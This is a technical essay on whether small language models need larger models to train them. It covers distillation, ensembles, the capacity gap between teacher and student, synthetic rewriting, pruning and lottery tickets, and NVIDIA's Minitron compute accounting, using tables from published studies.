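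Language models may be heading towards the first situation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year. The Stanford group therefore studied how good a model can get if text is fixed but compute is not. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and far more compute than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would advise.

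Under ordinary training, extra compute soon stopped helping. Models trained on the same text too many times began to memorise it, and their loss on unseen text rose. Making the models larger had the same effect, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this by increasing weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual strength. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, but towards a limit of 3.43.

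Kim and colleagues trained several models of 300 million parameters on the same text, with different random starting points and data orderings, and averaged their logits. An ensemble of only three got below the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Allen-Zhu and Li offer a theoretical explanation. If the data contain several patterns that would each be enough for most predictions, a single model tends to learn only some of them, and models trained separately learn different ones.

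The group then generated text with an ensemble of eight models, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter student on the mixture.

| Trained on 200 million tokens of web text | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best size | 3.75 |
| One 300-million model, strong weight decay | 3.57 |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
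| 300-million student of one 300-million teacher | about 3.43 |
| 300-million student of the ensemble of eight | 3.36 |
| Ensemble of eight 300-million models | 3.32 |
| Unlimited number of unlimited models (extrapolated) | 3.17 |

The student kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over a single model and needed an eighth of the compute to run. Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the extrapolated loss of 3.17, and 2.29 times as much to match a loss of 3.43. The distilled student's loss lies between the two, so ordinary training would need about two to five times as much text to match it.

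This route took more compute in total. Training the ensemble took at least eight times as much as training one of its members, and that excludes generating text and training the student. But using the additional compute to train the small model directly on more passes over the same text would have made it worse. Of the methods that Kim and colleagues tried, none that trained a single model directly would have reached 3.36, even with unlimited model size. When compute is plentiful and text is not, a scaling phase can therefore be worthwhile even for a single student, with all the compute counted.

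The result gives some support to Dean's claim that a developer can make many more passes over the data when training on a teacher's signal than when training on single correct tokens. It is consistent with the data processing inequality, because everything the student learned about the world was in the 200 million tokens, though one ordinary training run did not extract all of it.

This result is weaker evidence that any model had to be larger than the student. The ensemble had 2.4 billion parameters in total, but each member was the student's size. Kim and colleagues also distilled a single 300-million-parameter model into a fresh student of the same size, which reached about 3.43. That is more than half of the ensemble's improvement, achieved without training any model larger than the student. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret this as a hidden ensemble of two, since the student starts from a different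 random point and learns its own patterns in addition to the teacher's.

Today's small models train on tens of thousands of times more text than these did. Kim and colleagues repeated the ensemble experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the gain in data efficiency would persist with more, but they report results for distilled students only at 200 million tokens. They also tested a more realistic case by training an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight that saw 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 on three tests, while a single model that saw 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. Part of that gain came from the ensemble's better training settings, and they did not distil this ensemble into one model.

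## Whether the teacher has to be larger or stronger than the student

If a teacher's size matters only through its loss, as Busbridge and colleagues found, a small teacher that has trained long enough should be as useful as a large one. Lu and Liu, at Princeton, also tested teachers weaker than the student. They trained 24 teachers, using four sizes and six amounts of text, and paired each with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each pair, they tried six values of the mixing weight α and reported the best result.

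The table shows how much each teacher changed the student's average accuracy on 15 multiple-choice tests. The changes are percentages of the score the same student got when trained without a teacher, so a gain of 1 per cent would raise a score of 40.0 to 40.4.

| Teacher's training text | 0.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
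| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

A teacher smaller than the student and trained on less text (0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens) still raised the student's accuracy by 1.3 per cent. A teacher identical to the student except for its random seed raised accuracy by 1.5 per cent. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student worked best, ahead of both larger ones. Lu and Liu conclude that a teacher should suit its student and doesn't need to be strong.

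A weaker teacher can help because it makes different mistakes from the student. Lu and Liu checked, for about 500,000 tokens of text, whether the actual next token was among each model's ten most likely. The smallest teacher listed the right token when the undistilled student did not for 2.3 per cent of tokens, and the largest teacher did so for 4.9 per cent. On these tokens, distillation improved the student's perplexity by 30 to 40 per cent. Perplexity got worse by 55 to 65 per cent on tokens that only the undistilled student had listed, which is why weak teachers work best with a low α. Part of this pattern is a selection effect, since almost any other model would do better on tokens chosen because the first one missed them.

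### Noise and compute in the Princeton results

The accuracy figures are noisy. Lu and Liu trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model twice on 50 billion tokens, changing only the random seed, and the two runs scored 42.9 and 42.2 per cent, a relative difference of 1.7 per cent. That is larger than the gains from the small teacher and the identical one. Reporting the best of six values of α also raises every figure a little, and could produce a small gain even if the teacher had no effect.

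The ranking of the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens is also less certain than it looks. On five of the 15 tests, the student without a teacher scored about the same as guessing. One of the five, ANLI, tests whether a model can tell if one passage follows from another, and guessing scores 33.3 per cent. The student of the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher scored 35.9 per cent, and the student of the 8-billion one scored 30.3. This difference alone accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the two teachers in the table. Without the five tests, the order is the same, but the gains from the 1.7-, 3.8- and 8-billion-parameter teachers are 4.0, 3.6 and 3.4 per cent, and these differences are too small to mean much.

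Perplexity is a steadier measure than accuracy. Two 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds were within 0.3 per cent of each other on the kind of text they had trained on. The teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens worsened the student's perplexity, so the gain in accuracy was probably luck. But a teacher of the same size that had trained on 50 billion tokens improved the student's perplexity by 1.6 per cent on 11 other collections of text, including code, news and court cases. Larger teachers gave the best results. On the other collections, the 8-billion-parameter teacher improved perplexity by up to 8.9 per cent and the 1.7-billion-parameter one by up to 7.6 per cent.

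Lu and Liu repeated the comparison with other students, training every teacher and student on 50 billion tokens. Teachers identical to their students raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.1 per cent, with the largest gain for the largest student. Weaker teachers were less reliable. For the 8-billion-parameter student, every smaller teacher worsened perplexity on the kind of text used in training but improved it on other kinds.

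Developers usually train small models for much longer than this. When Lu and Liu trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student and its teachers on 300 billion tokens each, a teacher identical to the student raised accuracy by 1.0 per cent, while the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher raised it by 3.4 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter teacher by 3.1 per cent. They tried only one value of α, a low one that tends to suit weak teachers, but the larger teachers still helped much more.

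None of this saved compute. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that gave the 4.3 per cent gain had trained on six times as many tokens as the student, which took six times the compute. Running the teacher and training the student bring the total to 7.3 times what the student would have needed on its own. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model without a teacher on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion takes only 1.6 times as much compute, and it raised average accuracy from 40.1 to 41.9 per cent. Averaged test by test, as in the table, the gain is about 5.3 per cent, which is more than any teacher achieved.

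The teacher in this example was also a better model than its student, scoring 43.2 per cent against about 41.7. Since they are the same size, a developer who had the teacher would use it instead. Even an existing 8-billion-parameter teacher would not have saved compute here, because running it on 50 billion tokens takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training the student. Together, the two steps take about 2.6 times as much compute as training the student alone. The experiment is evidence about what a teacher's signal contains, but it does not show how to produce models with less compute.

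### Learning from an identical model

A network trained on the outputs of another network with the same design can beat one trained on the labels alone. "Born-Again Networks" (2018), by Furlanello and colleagues, showed this in image recognition and was the first to do so, according to Lu and Liu. The Stanford experiment with 200 million tokens of text later found the same effect in language models.

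Other researchers have attributed the benefit to regularisation, or discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely. Label smoothing, a simple example, takes a little probability from the correct answer and spreads it over the others, so the model learns to be less certain. If distillation did only this, it would not need a teacher.

Lu and Liu's results count against this explanation. They calculated that label smoothing should help most on easy tokens, where a model tends to be overconfident. But distillation improved perplexity by at most about 1 per cent on tokens that were easy for the undistilled student, and by 4 to 12 per cent on the hardest. The teacher's probabilities therefore seem to carry information about particular tokens, even when the teacher is no larger than the student.

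A developer who had never trained a larger model could still get some of the benefit of soft targets by training a small model and using it to teach another of the same size. It is still unclear how much of a large teacher's benefit this can replace. At 300 billion tokens, a same-size teacher produced less than a third of the accuracy gain from a large one.

### The capacity gap

Image recognition researchers noticed the capacity gap, where a better teacher produces a worse student, years before developers distilled language models at scale. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) found that the most accurate teachers did not produce the most accurate students. They considered whether the student copied a large teacher well but gained no accuracy from it, or was unable to copy it. The student and teacher gave different answers much more often when the largest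 teacher was used, so Cho and Hariharan concluded that the student was too small to imitate it well.

One proposed remedy is to stop the teacher's training early, while it is still easy to copy. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead used a "teacher assistant", a medium-sized network that learns from the large one and then teaches the small one. *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020) reports that they found longer chains produced better students, up to three steps. Because errors can build up along such a chain, the method in the 2020 paper has each student learn from all the networks before it.

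The size of the student may not be the only cause. *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Disitllation* (2020) reports that a 14-layer image network got worse when its teacher had more than 32 layers, but attributes this to the teacher's confidence. The paper argues that this confidence is hard for the student to copy and doesn't help it with new images, so its method removes confidence from what the student has to match. If this explanation is right, a better loss could close some of the gap without a larger student.

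*Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) calls the problem in language models "large teacher, poor student" and explains it as a trade-off. A larger teacher makes fewer errors, but the student makes more errors in copying it. The distillation scaling law has the same trade-off. Busbridge and colleagues report that, in the experiments behind that law, the KL divergence between teacher and student increased with the teacher's size in every case.

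For the kind of text the models trained on, Lu and Liu also found that a teacher's loss predicts how useful it is. When α was high, teachers of all four sizes fell on nearly the same line. But on other kinds of text, a small teacher could beat a larger one that had a lower loss. Lu and Liu suggest that the small teacher did better because it had trained on more text and so covered more subjects. This is compatible with the law that Busbridge and colleagues found, since they fitted it to loss on the training kind of text. A developer who wants a generally capable student should probably not choose the teacher by its loss alone.

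The gap also appears when the student trains on reasoning that the teacher wrote. Size may not be the only mismatch, since a student can also struggle to learn from a teacher that reasons at much greater length. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists but argues that nobody had tested how much it matters in realistic use. It warns against applying explanations from logit distillation to training on written reasoning, because the student never sees the teacher's probabilities.

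Because of the capacity gap, the strongest teacher may not be the best one, but a teacher stronger than the best one can still help. In the Princeton study, the 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens was stronger than the best teacher, and its student still improved on all three measures.

### How large a model has to be to rewrite text

Karpathy's argument that models must grow before they can shrink depends on large models cleaning up the training text, but a small model might be enough for that. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested this in *BeyondWeb* (2025) by having different models rewrite the same 10 billion tokens of good web text. It trained each new 1-billion-parameter student on the original text plus one rewritten version, 20 billion tokens in all. For comparison, another student trained on the original text twice. The scores are averages over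 14 tests.

| Model that rewrote the text | Its own test score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original text twice) | | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | not given | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | not given | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61.2 | 49.2 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7 billion | 66.0 | 48.9 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59.6 | 49.9 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 66.6 | 49.5 |

A rewriter no larger than the student achieved about half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's gain, and the 3-billion-parameter one achieved about nine tenths. The rewriters' test scores did not predict the quality of their text. OLMo 2 had the lowest score of the four compared but produced the best student. The four students differed by at most one point, though, and the paper reports only one training run for each, so their exact order may be chance.

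The researchers also compared rewriting with writing from memory. One student was trained on Cosmopedia, a public collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a much larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote about set topics. It scored 47.1. A student trained on plain summaries of web pages by the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 46.7. The larger model's knowledge therefore added little beyond what a smaller model could provide by summarizing web pages.

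Small rewriters also save a lot of compute. By the 2N rule, an 8-billion-parameter model uses 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write 10 billion tokens, which is more than the roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ used to train the student. A 1-billion-parameter rewriter uses only 2 × 10¹⁹. Developers can reuse the text for many students, as they can with a teacher's stored probabilities.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) similarly found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training data. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. Most of the study used synthetic text from one 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral 7B. In long training runs, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times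 faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and textbooks that the model wrote from keywords were clearly worse.

This is a problem for the idea that models could write a perfect training set, at least with a rewriter of this size. But the loss was measured on ordinary English text, excluding code and mathematics. Karpathy wants text that teaches reasoning without incidental facts, and a model trained on such text could be better at solving problems even if it were worse at predicting ordinary pages.

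There may also be a minimum size for a useful rewriter. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a test in which existing models were trained further on a text of only 1.3 million tokens, along with rewritten versions of it, and then answered questions about the content. Rewriting helped only once the models were large enough. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters improved when they trained on their own rewrites, and beyond some point a more capable rewriter gave no further improvement.

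### Many cheap solutions or a few expensive ones

A strong teacher should have a greater advantage in solving hard problems than in rewriting web pages, because the work is more demanding, but a weaker teacher can make more attempts with the same compute. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemma 2 27B write 10 solutions to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and Gemma 2 9B write 30. They kept the solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned three students on each teacher's set.

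A small model's extra attempts can more than make up for its lower success rate. With ten attempts, a large model that solves a problem one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution. With thirty attempts, a small model that solves it one time in ten has a 96 per cent chance. But if the large model succeeds one time in 50 and the small one only one time in 1,000, the same numbers of attempts give them chances of 18 and 3 per cent. The method therefore favours the small model on problems it has a reasonable chance of solving.

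On MATH, the smaller model solved 6 per cent more of the problems and produced more than twice as many different correct solutions per problem. But in a check of 50 solutions from each model, the share that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning was 7 per cent higher for the smaller model.

Bansal and colleagues repeated the test with two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google does not publish their sizes, so the researchers spent the same amount on each model, which bought 35 solutions from Flash for every one from Pro. The table shows each student's relative improvement from training on solutions from Flash, the weaker model, rather than Pro.

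| Student | Gemma 2 9B instead of 27B, equal compute | Flash instead of Pro, equal price | Flash instead of Pro, one seventh of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +5.8% | +31.6% | +19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +2.0% | +14.4% | +9.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +4.3% | +10.9% | +5.7% |

Gemma 2 27B learned more from the 9-billion-parameter model's solutions than from its own. The effect was larger with Gemini but is harder to interpret, because price is a poor measure of compute and one solution per problem from Pro is a very small sample. Pro solved 61 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, while Flash solved 81 per cent with 35 attempts at each.

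The weaker model's advantage depended on the number of attempts. When both Gemma models wrote one solution per problem, students did better with the larger model's text. The advantage also depended partly on having an answer key to filter out wrong solutions, which made up more than 65 per cent of each Gemma model's unfiltered output. Without the key, the larger Gemma model's text was slightly better, even when another model screened the solutions, though Flash kept its advantage over Pro in that test. In programming, the benefit of using the weaker model varied from case to case.

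The answer key supplies information that neither teacher has, and the teacher that uses less compute per attempt gains more from it because it makes more attempts. Checking attempts against an answer key resembles reinforcement learning. It lets developers use compute and checking in place of some of a teacher's strength, but only for work that someone can check.

### The biggest model and the smallest

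These studies contradict the simple claim that the biggest model makes the smallest one good. Students often learned as much from a moderately larger teacher as from the largest one, and sometimes from a teacher their own size. Dean's version is harder to test this way because he was talking about frontier models. The largest teacher in the Princeton study had 8 billion parameters, and the largest rewriter in DatologyAI's study had 14 billion. The only teacher close to the frontier of its day was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bansal and colleagues compared with Flash at equal spending. A developer who has a frontier model and can afford to run it may still get a better student from it.

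A medium-sized teacher's ability may also come from a larger model. Google has documented distillation for the Gemma 2 family, and Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text that other models generated. With teacher assistants, this dependence is deliberate, because the large model first teaches the medium one, which then teaches the small one. The capacity gap may therefore mean only that the large model should teach the small one indirectly, so it doesn't prove that the large model was unnecessary.

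A cleaner test would take two medium-sized teachers of equal ability, one distilled from a large model and one trained directly, and use each to train an identical student. The distillation scaling law predicts that the two students would have equal loss on web text, because a student's loss depends on the teacher only through the teacher's loss. The large model would then have affected only how much compute the medium-sized teacher needed to reach that loss.

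## Whether training needs more parameters than the finished model

A single model can also start training with more parameters than it ends with. In pruning, a developer trains a large network, removes the parts that contribute least, and trains the rest a little longer. The resulting small network may perform better than the same network trained from scratch.

A network's size limits what it can represent, but training determines how much of that it learns. Training starts from random parameters and makes many small changes, each chosen to lower the loss. It can get stuck at a set of parameters that no small change improves, even when a much better set exists.

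Suppose a task needs one unit that detects a certain feature, and one random unit in ten starts close enough for training to turn it into that detector. A network with a single unit has the capacity for the task but learns it only 10 per cent of the time. In a network with 20 units, at least one starts close enough 88 per cent of the time, and the developer can delete the other 19 after training.

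### Shallow students and deep teachers

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, found a gap of this kind between capacity and trainability. They trained shallow networks, with one hidden layer, and deeper networks, with several, to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, in TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. The best were convolutional networks, which apply the same small detector at many positions in the input. Ba and Caruana also trained shallow networks to copy the averaged logits of nine convolutional networks.

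| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Phoneme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Correct labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer | Correct labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers | Correct labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Convolutional | Correct labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks together | Correct labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer | The nine networks' logits | 12 million | 21.6% |
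| One hidden layer | The nine networks' logits | 180 million | 20.0% |

A shallow network with 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1 per cent when trained on the labels and 21.6 per cent when trained to copy the teachers. A shallow network of that size can therefore reach 21.6 per cent, but training on the labels did not find the parameters that do so. For the copying, Ba and Caruana used only the recordings in the original training set, without their labels.

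Adding parameters did not make up for the lack of teachers. When trained on the labels, the shallow network with 180 million parameters did slightly worse than the one with 12 million, and Ba and Caruana report that shallow networks began to overfit before they learned functions as accurate as those of deep networks. Each of the nine teachers was about the size of the smaller student. The experiment shows that a small network may need help to reach its capacity, but the help came from the teachers' depth and from averaging several of them, and no single network had to be much larger than the student.

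In a similar test on small photographs, training a shallow network to copy an ensemble cut its error rate from 21.8 to 14.2 per cent. This comparison isolates the effect of copying less well, because the student also trained on a million extra images that the teachers had labelled.

Ba and Caruana blamed the training methods of the time for most of the gap, and thought better ones might train accurate shallow networks directly. If they were right, the teacher compensated for a weakness in those methods. A failure to train a small network directly is evidence about the methods tried, and later methods may succeed.

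### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, offered an explanation of why large networks are easier to train. A large network contains a huge number of smaller ones, made up of some of its connections. By chance, one of these may have starting values that suit the task. Frankle and Carbin call it a winning ticket, and they look for it as follows:

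1. Give a network random starting parameters and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the parameters that have ended up closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining parameters to their saved starting values.
5. Train this smaller network by itself and compare it with the original.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated the cycle of training, pruning and resetting many times, because pruning a little each round produced smaller winning tickets than pruning all at once.

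One of Frankle and Carbin's networks had 266,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits. When cut to 21 per cent of its parameters, it reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With further cuts, its accuracy stayed above the full network's until only 3.6 per cent of the parameters were left. They then kept the same connections but drew new random starting values. At 21 per cent, the network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss as it had with the original values, and was half a percentage point less accurate, so the pattern of connections alone could not explain the success.

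They also conjecture, without testing it, that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialized subnetwork. If so, extra parameters help because a larger network contains more subnetworks, which makes it more likely that one of them is well initialized.

A winning ticket trains to full accuracy by itself, so training doesn't need the other parameters once someone knows which connections to keep and what values to start them at. But the only known way to find this out was to train the large network, often 15 times or more.

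### Training the pruned network from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, questioned whether pruned networks need the parameters they inherit from the large one. They took image networks that others had pruned and retrained them from new random parameters. In one version, the small network made as many passes over the data as the large one had. In another, it trained for longer, until it had used as much compute as the large network, although on ImageNet they at most doubled the number of passes. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

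| Network and what was removed | Full network | Pruned and fine-tuned | From scratch, same passes | From scratch, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, whole filters | 73.3 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| VGG-11, half of its channels | 70.8 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| VGG-16, 60% of individual weights | 73.4 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| ResNet-50, 60% of individual weights | 76.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 74.9 |

In the upper two rows, pruning removed whole units, leaving an ordinary but narrower network. Training that network from scratch matched or beat pruning, as it did for nearly all the methods of this kind that Liu and colleagues tested. In the lower two rows, pruning removed individual weights, leaving irregular gaps. Networks with such gaps were harder to train from scratch, and the pruned ResNet-50 stayed more than a point ahead of the version trained from scratch, even when that version was trained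 for longer.

Some pruning methods also choose how wide each layer should be, which requires a trained large network. On the older VGG networks, choosing widths this way gave the same accuracy as narrowing every layer equally, with only a fifth of the parameters. But Liu and colleagues found that widths learned from one VGG network on one dataset worked nearly as well for a different VGG network on another dataset, so a large network had to be trained only once to find them. On more modern networks, narrowing every layer equally was often just as good.

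The two groups also disagreed about winning tickets, largely because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Liu and colleagues removed 80 per cent of VGG-16's weights and compared the original starting values with new random ones. At a low learning rate, the original values gave 92.8 per cent accuracy and the random ones 92.1. At the usual rate, which is ten times higher, both gave 93.7, so the winning ticket had an advantage only at the low rate, where both networks were less accurate.

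Frankle and Carbin accept that random starting values are good enough at this level of pruning, but they found that the original values matter when more weights are removed. When they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, they could find winning tickets in a VGG-19 network with up to 98.5 per cent of its weights removed, and random starting values did much worse at that level.

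Both findings can therefore be true. The lottery ticket result holds only when individual weights are pruned, usually many of them, and the learning rate is low or rises gradually. Frankle and Carbin tested it only on small image datasets. Liu and colleagues' result holds only when the pruning is structured or moderate and the small network is trained for long enough. It may also depend on the pruning method, since *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer methods, which adjust the weights and the choice of connections together, beat a random restart.

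Small language models are usually dense networks, with no missing connections. The image experiments give little reason to think a larger network must be trained first to get a dense one.

### Large language models, cut down

The case for starting large is somewhat better for language models. In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 3 to 24 layers and various widths, each for a million seconds (nearly 12 days). They then fine-tuned the models on a language test and shrank them by pruning individual weights or storing each weight with fewer bits. For most memory limits, heavily compressed large models were more accurate than lightly compressed small ones.

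There were two reasons for this. Large models learned enough extra from each training step to make up for the slower steps. They also lost less accuracy when compressed, and Li and colleagues checked that this was because the models were larger, not because they had been trained less relative to their size.

Every model had the same training time, so the experiment compares how efficiently models of different sizes train. It does not test whether a small model could catch up if it trained for longer. The advantage of larger models also depended on having plenty of text. With 5 per cent of the data, the largest models trained no faster than smaller ones, and with 1 per cent they overfitted and did worse. The work is from 2020, two years before Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should put more of their compute into training on more text and less into making models larger.

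*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of extra parameters more exactly by pruning models during pretraining. The models started with 58 million to 468 million parameters and lost 20 to 80 per cent of the weights in their main layers. The paper tested 80 combinations of schedule, pruning level and training length. It found that it worked well to train the full model for the first quarter of the compute, prune gradually over the next half, and train the pruned model for the last quarter.

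The final loss followed the usual scaling law with one change:

L = E + A/N̄^α + B/D^β

N̄ is the average number of parameters over the training run. The reasoning is that each step lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the compute it uses, and that compute is proportional to the number of parameters remaining, so the total reduction depends on the average. Pruning also makes the loss jump, but the model soon recovers.

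Suppose a model is pruned during training from 1 billion parameters to 200 million. On the recommended schedule it averages about 400 million, so it should reach the same loss as a model that has 400 million parameters throughout and trains on the same text. Both use the same training compute, 6N̄D, but the pruned model is half the size at the end. This twofold difference in size was the largest that Jin and colleagues reached without losing quality.

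The same compute would train an ordinary 200-million-parameter model on twice as much text. By the scaling law, that model would do worse, because all these runs were already far past the compute-optimal point, where adding parameters helps more than adding text. The extra parameters also lower the limit that the loss approaches as text increases. If α is one third, doubling N̄ reduces the parameter penalty by about 21 per cent. The model therefore benefits from having been larger, without a teacher or a separate large model.

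The rule can't hold for every pruning schedule. If it did, a developer could train a huge model almost to the end, then remove nearly all its weights without losing quality. Jin and colleagues found that spending half of the compute before any pruning gave worse results, particularly for the most heavily pruned models, which had too little time to recover. Their method removes individual weights, which gives little speedup on current chips. Their software only masked the removed weights, so it did up to five times as much computation as they counted. It is unknown whether the factor of two would hold for a model with whole units removed.

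### Minitron and the uncounted parent

NVIDIA's Minitron models run faster on ordinary chips because whole units have been removed from them. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The researchers ran 1,024 text samples through the parent model, Nemotron-4 15B, measured how strongly each unit responded, and removed those that responded most weakly. They then trained the pruned model by logit distillation, with the parent as its teacher.

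Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, applied the method to other companies' models. They did not have those models' training text, so they first fine-tuned each parent model on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's own text. Developers outside NVIDIA have also used the method, for example to make the compressed model for Polish described in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026).

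| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B, parent | 15.6 billion | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 | 35.4 |
| Minitron 8B, pruned from it | 8.3 billion | 94 billion | 63.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| Nemotron-3 8B, trained directly | 8.5 billion | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 24.0 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained directly | 8 billion | over 15 trillion | 65.3 | 50.3 | 28.1 |
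| Mistral NeMo 12B, parent | 12.2 billion | not given | 69.0 | 56.4 | 23.8 |
| MN-Minitron 8B, pruned from it | 8.4 billion | 380 billion | 69.5 | 58.5 | 36.2 |

NVIDIA's best-known claim is that a pruned model needs up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch. The figure matches the ratio between the 3.8 trillion tokens used to train Nemotron-3 8B and the 94 billion used for Minitron 8B, but it excludes the 8 trillion tokens used to train Minitron's parent model. The later paper also claims a 40-fold reduction, comparing 380 billion tokens with the 15 trillion used for Llama 3.1 8B. That comparison excludes the pretraining of the Mistral parent model.

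Muralidharan and colleagues also give a figure that includes the compute for training the parent, the largest model in the family. A training step takes 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the 15-billion-parameter model, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for the 8-billion one and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the 4-billion one. If all three train directly for the same number of steps, the total is 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per step. If only the largest trains directly and each of the others needs a fortieth of the steps, the total falls to about 4.5 × 10¹⁷, a reduction by a factor of 1.8. Including the compute for running the parent as a teacher, which this calculation omits, lowers the factor to about 1.77.

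A developer who wants only the 8-billion-parameter model uses less compute by training it directly. Direct training takes 2.5 units, while training the parent and pruning it takes about 4.46, or 1.8 times as much. Training a teacher for a single student usually takes more compute than training the student directly.

Llama 3 8B, which had no larger parent model, scored about the same as Minitron 8B, so the benchmark scores do not show that small models need a parent. Nemotron-3 8B, which also had no parent, scored much worse than either, but it belonged to an earlier generation, so its lower scores may not be due to the lack of a parent.

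Muralidharan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with 4-billion-parameter models, giving each the same compute, not counting the compute used to train the parent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a description.

| 4-billion-parameter model | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, ordinary training | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Pruned from 15 billion, ordinary training | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
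| Pruned from 15 billion, distilled | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B, distilled | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Inherited parameters accounted for nearly all of the gain on HellaSwag. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25, they made no difference until the model also learned from the parent's probabilities. A model trained the ordinary way from a random start still scored close to guessing after 400 billion tokens. But these runs were short by current standards, and they show that inherited parameters speed up training more than they show that a model can't do as well without them. Liu and colleagues found that pruned image networks do as well when trained from scratch, if given time to catch up. They also noted that pruning is faster when a trained large network is already available or when a developer wants models of several sizes.

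### How much larger the parent has to be

The last row of that table also shows that a larger parent is not always better. Pruning the 15-billion-parameter model straight to 4 billion removes 73 per cent of its weights, and the result scored almost 5 points lower on MMLU than a model pruned to 8 billion first. The two-step model also benefited from the training that made Minitron 8B, which the comparison doesn't count. Even so, Muralidharan and colleagues advise developers to prune from the model closest in size to the one they want, though they got better results by keeping the 15-billion-parameter model as the teacher.

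In NVIDIA's experiments, the original models had 1.5 to 4 times as many parameters as the models pruned from them. Jin and colleagues achieved a lossless gain of a factor of two with models that began up to five times larger than they ended. Winning tickets allow much higher ratios, but these were found in image networks far too large for their tasks. At NVIDIA's ratios, a developer who wants a 4-billion-parameter language model would start from one with about 6 to 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the 671 billion in DeepSeek V3.2.

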